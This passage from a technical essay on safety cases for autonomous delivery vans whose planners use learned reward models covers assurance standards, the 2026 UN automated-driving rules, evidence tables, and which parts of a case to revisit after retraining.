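- Testers could measure coverage by counting the combinations of state and action that they have tried. This works for small problems with a countable list of states. For the van, somebody would first have to divide gaps, speeds and weather into bands.

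An appendix relates the objectives to UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products that also relies on a safety case.

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) discusses rewards more briefly. It says developers should explicitly consider the limitations of reinforcement learning during assurance, with a test for each. These limitations include reward functions that differ from what the designer intended. One solution it recommends is human feedback, including people's rankings of behaviour. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it presents a learned objective as a remedy for a bad reward.

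*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) supplies ready-made arguments for several parts of a safety case, including hazard analysis, safety monitors and changes to the system over time. Its example of a learned component is a sensor, so a team with a reward model would have to adapt the template. The templates for "argument defeaters" are more useful for that team. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence looks good. An obvious defeater for the van is that the model under test produced the test grades. Another is that the planner has changed since the tests.

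Few complete safety cases for reinforcement learning are publicly available. Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) produced one for a learned component on the Quanser QCar, a small self-driving vehicle. According to Imrie and colleagues, the work applied three stages of AMLAS to an existing component and concentrated on hazard analysis, safety requirements and deployment. A team that writes its case this late can document the reward function, but can change it only if it is willing to train again. Any developer who buys a finished policy or reward model is in the same position, and should at least ask the supplier for the development log.

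### The safety case in the UN rules

A safety case is becoming a legal requirement for self-driving cars in much of the world. A United Nations forum adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties and certify vehicles in different ways.

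UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But under the United Nations treaty notice for Regulation 185 (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, so that regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them object.

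According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This helps a developer with an unusual component, because no fixed test has to fit it, but it also makes the quality of the argument more important. The reports mention an annex that lists the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals in similar detail. If the van's developers had read that list before recording their clips, they would probably have noticed how few showed a cyclist.

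Under the rules, an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is valuable for a learned objective because it describes good driving without depending on the developers' own data. But somebody has to decide how to measure it, and Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator that a comparison with a hypothetical driver isn't enough without objective criteria. Developers may want to use a learned evaluator to supply those criteria, but if the van's developers used their reward model to decide what a careful driver would do, they would get the answer that a careful driver passes at 70 centimetres.

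Consumer Reports also warned that, without independent review, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides that its vehicle is safe enough. The risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts afterwards. Outside review is especially important for a learned objective, because the developers who chose the clips, recruited the viewers and read the scores are unlikely to notice what they all left out.

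Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release and report on them. Crash reports alone would miss a close pass that frightens a cyclist without touching them. Consumer Reports also asks for exposure data, such as miles driven, because incident counts mean little without it. For the van, the natural measure of exposure is the number of cyclists it overtakes.

The monitoring measures should not come from the reward model. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), tested simple physical measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The first score means that a randomly chosen crash would rank as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, which is good for a quantity any engineer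 can check. Neither measure covers the space beside a cyclist, so the van would need a sideways measure too.

The rules are already under discussion again. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, need their own requirements. One of its concerns is that the root cause of an accident is hard to find. When developers have trained such a system on a reward model, the root cause may be in the reward model, which is never installed in the car. This is another reason to archive every reward model. In November, the UN working party followed with a guidance document on evidence and the structure of safety cases.

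### Evidence for a policy and for an objective

An assessor could use the following table for either van. The middle column applies to the van that learned to drive by imitation, and the right-hand column to the van that follows a reward model:

| Evidence | What to ask for a policy | What to ask for an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Limits on behaviour, such as a 1.5-metre gap, and how often the van may break them | Pairs of plans that the objective must rank correctly, and exchange rates that a named person has approved |
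| Data | Drives or simulations that match the conditions of use | Comparisons that show each hazard, with records of who made them and how the team settled disagreements |
| Tests | Trials in random and in deliberately difficult situations | The same trials, plus scores for chosen pairs and a review of the plans that the optimiser selects |
| Independence | Testers outside the development team | Also new viewers, and a measure of success that doesn't use the objective's scores |
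| Monitoring | Collisions, near misses and interventions, per mile or per overtake | Also highly scored plans that people or physical measurements rate badly |
| Change control | New tests after a change to the policy, the sensors or the streets | New tests after a change to the objective or the optimiser, and a review of every result that the old objective graded |

Most of the evidence in the right-hand column is needed in addition to the evidence about behaviour, because a van with a perfect objective can still have a faulty planner. If a conventional constraint covers the gap, the objective needs evidence only for the choices the constraint leaves open.

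For a training-time objective, the assessor needs the evidence in both columns. If time is short, the policy tests should come first, because only the policy can hurt anybody. But a team that skips the evidence about the objective in the right-hand column will have to start again with every new policy, and won't know whether the reward keeps producing the same fault.

### What retraining should reopen

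Consumer Reports notes that under the UN draft a safety case has to be updated as the software changes so that its claims remain valid. If the van's developers retrain the reward model every month, redoing the whole case each time is impractical, so they have to decide in advance which parts to revisit after an update.

Some parts can stay closed. A cyclist's injuries would be no less severe after the update, the written safety goals still apply, and the conventional program that checks the gap is unchanged. The team should reopen anything that depended on the old scores:

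- the evidence that the comparisons are relevant, balanced and complete, because the data have changed
- the required rankings and the exchange rates
- the plans that the current planner selects in a fixed set of scenes
- the failure frequencies in the hazard analysis, and the list of scenarios that the team had classed as harmless
- the estimate of how often the van meets cyclists, if the reward model also helps to choose routes.

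If the team uses the reward model to train a policy instead of running it in the van, they also have to requalify the reward model as a development tool and verify the whole new policy, not just the intended improvement.

A higher average score after an update may mean only that the new reward model gives higher scores to the same driving. The team can use both the old and new models to score driving from before and after the update, but both models may miss the same problems, so the main comparison should use physical measurements in metres and seconds.

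The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that some evidence from one version of an algorithm can carry over to the next, but that confidence in this evidence declines as versions accumulate. It recommends a minimum set of tests that developers always run. For the van, those tests should compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous month's version. If the only rule were that the average gap must not shrink by more than two centimetres per update, a gap that started at 1.8 metres could shrink to 1.56 metres over a year of monthly updates without failing a check.

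The developers also have to collect new statistical evidence after each update. To show with 95% confidence that the new version meets the target of one close pass in 20,000 overtakes, they need about 60,000 overtakes without a close pass, or 300,000 miles of driving. A fleet of 1,000 vans, each driving 60 miles a day, covers that distance in five days, but the whole fleet runs an unproven version during that time.

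A cautious team would try the update on 50 vans first. Those vans would need 100 days to make 60,000 overtakes, and by then the developers would have retrained the reward model three more times. They can't combine monthly updates and a small trial fleet with this much road evidence for every version. They could retrain less often, supply the missing evidence with simulation checked against real overtakes, or base the claim about cyclists on the gap-checking program, whose evidence doesn't depend on the reward model.
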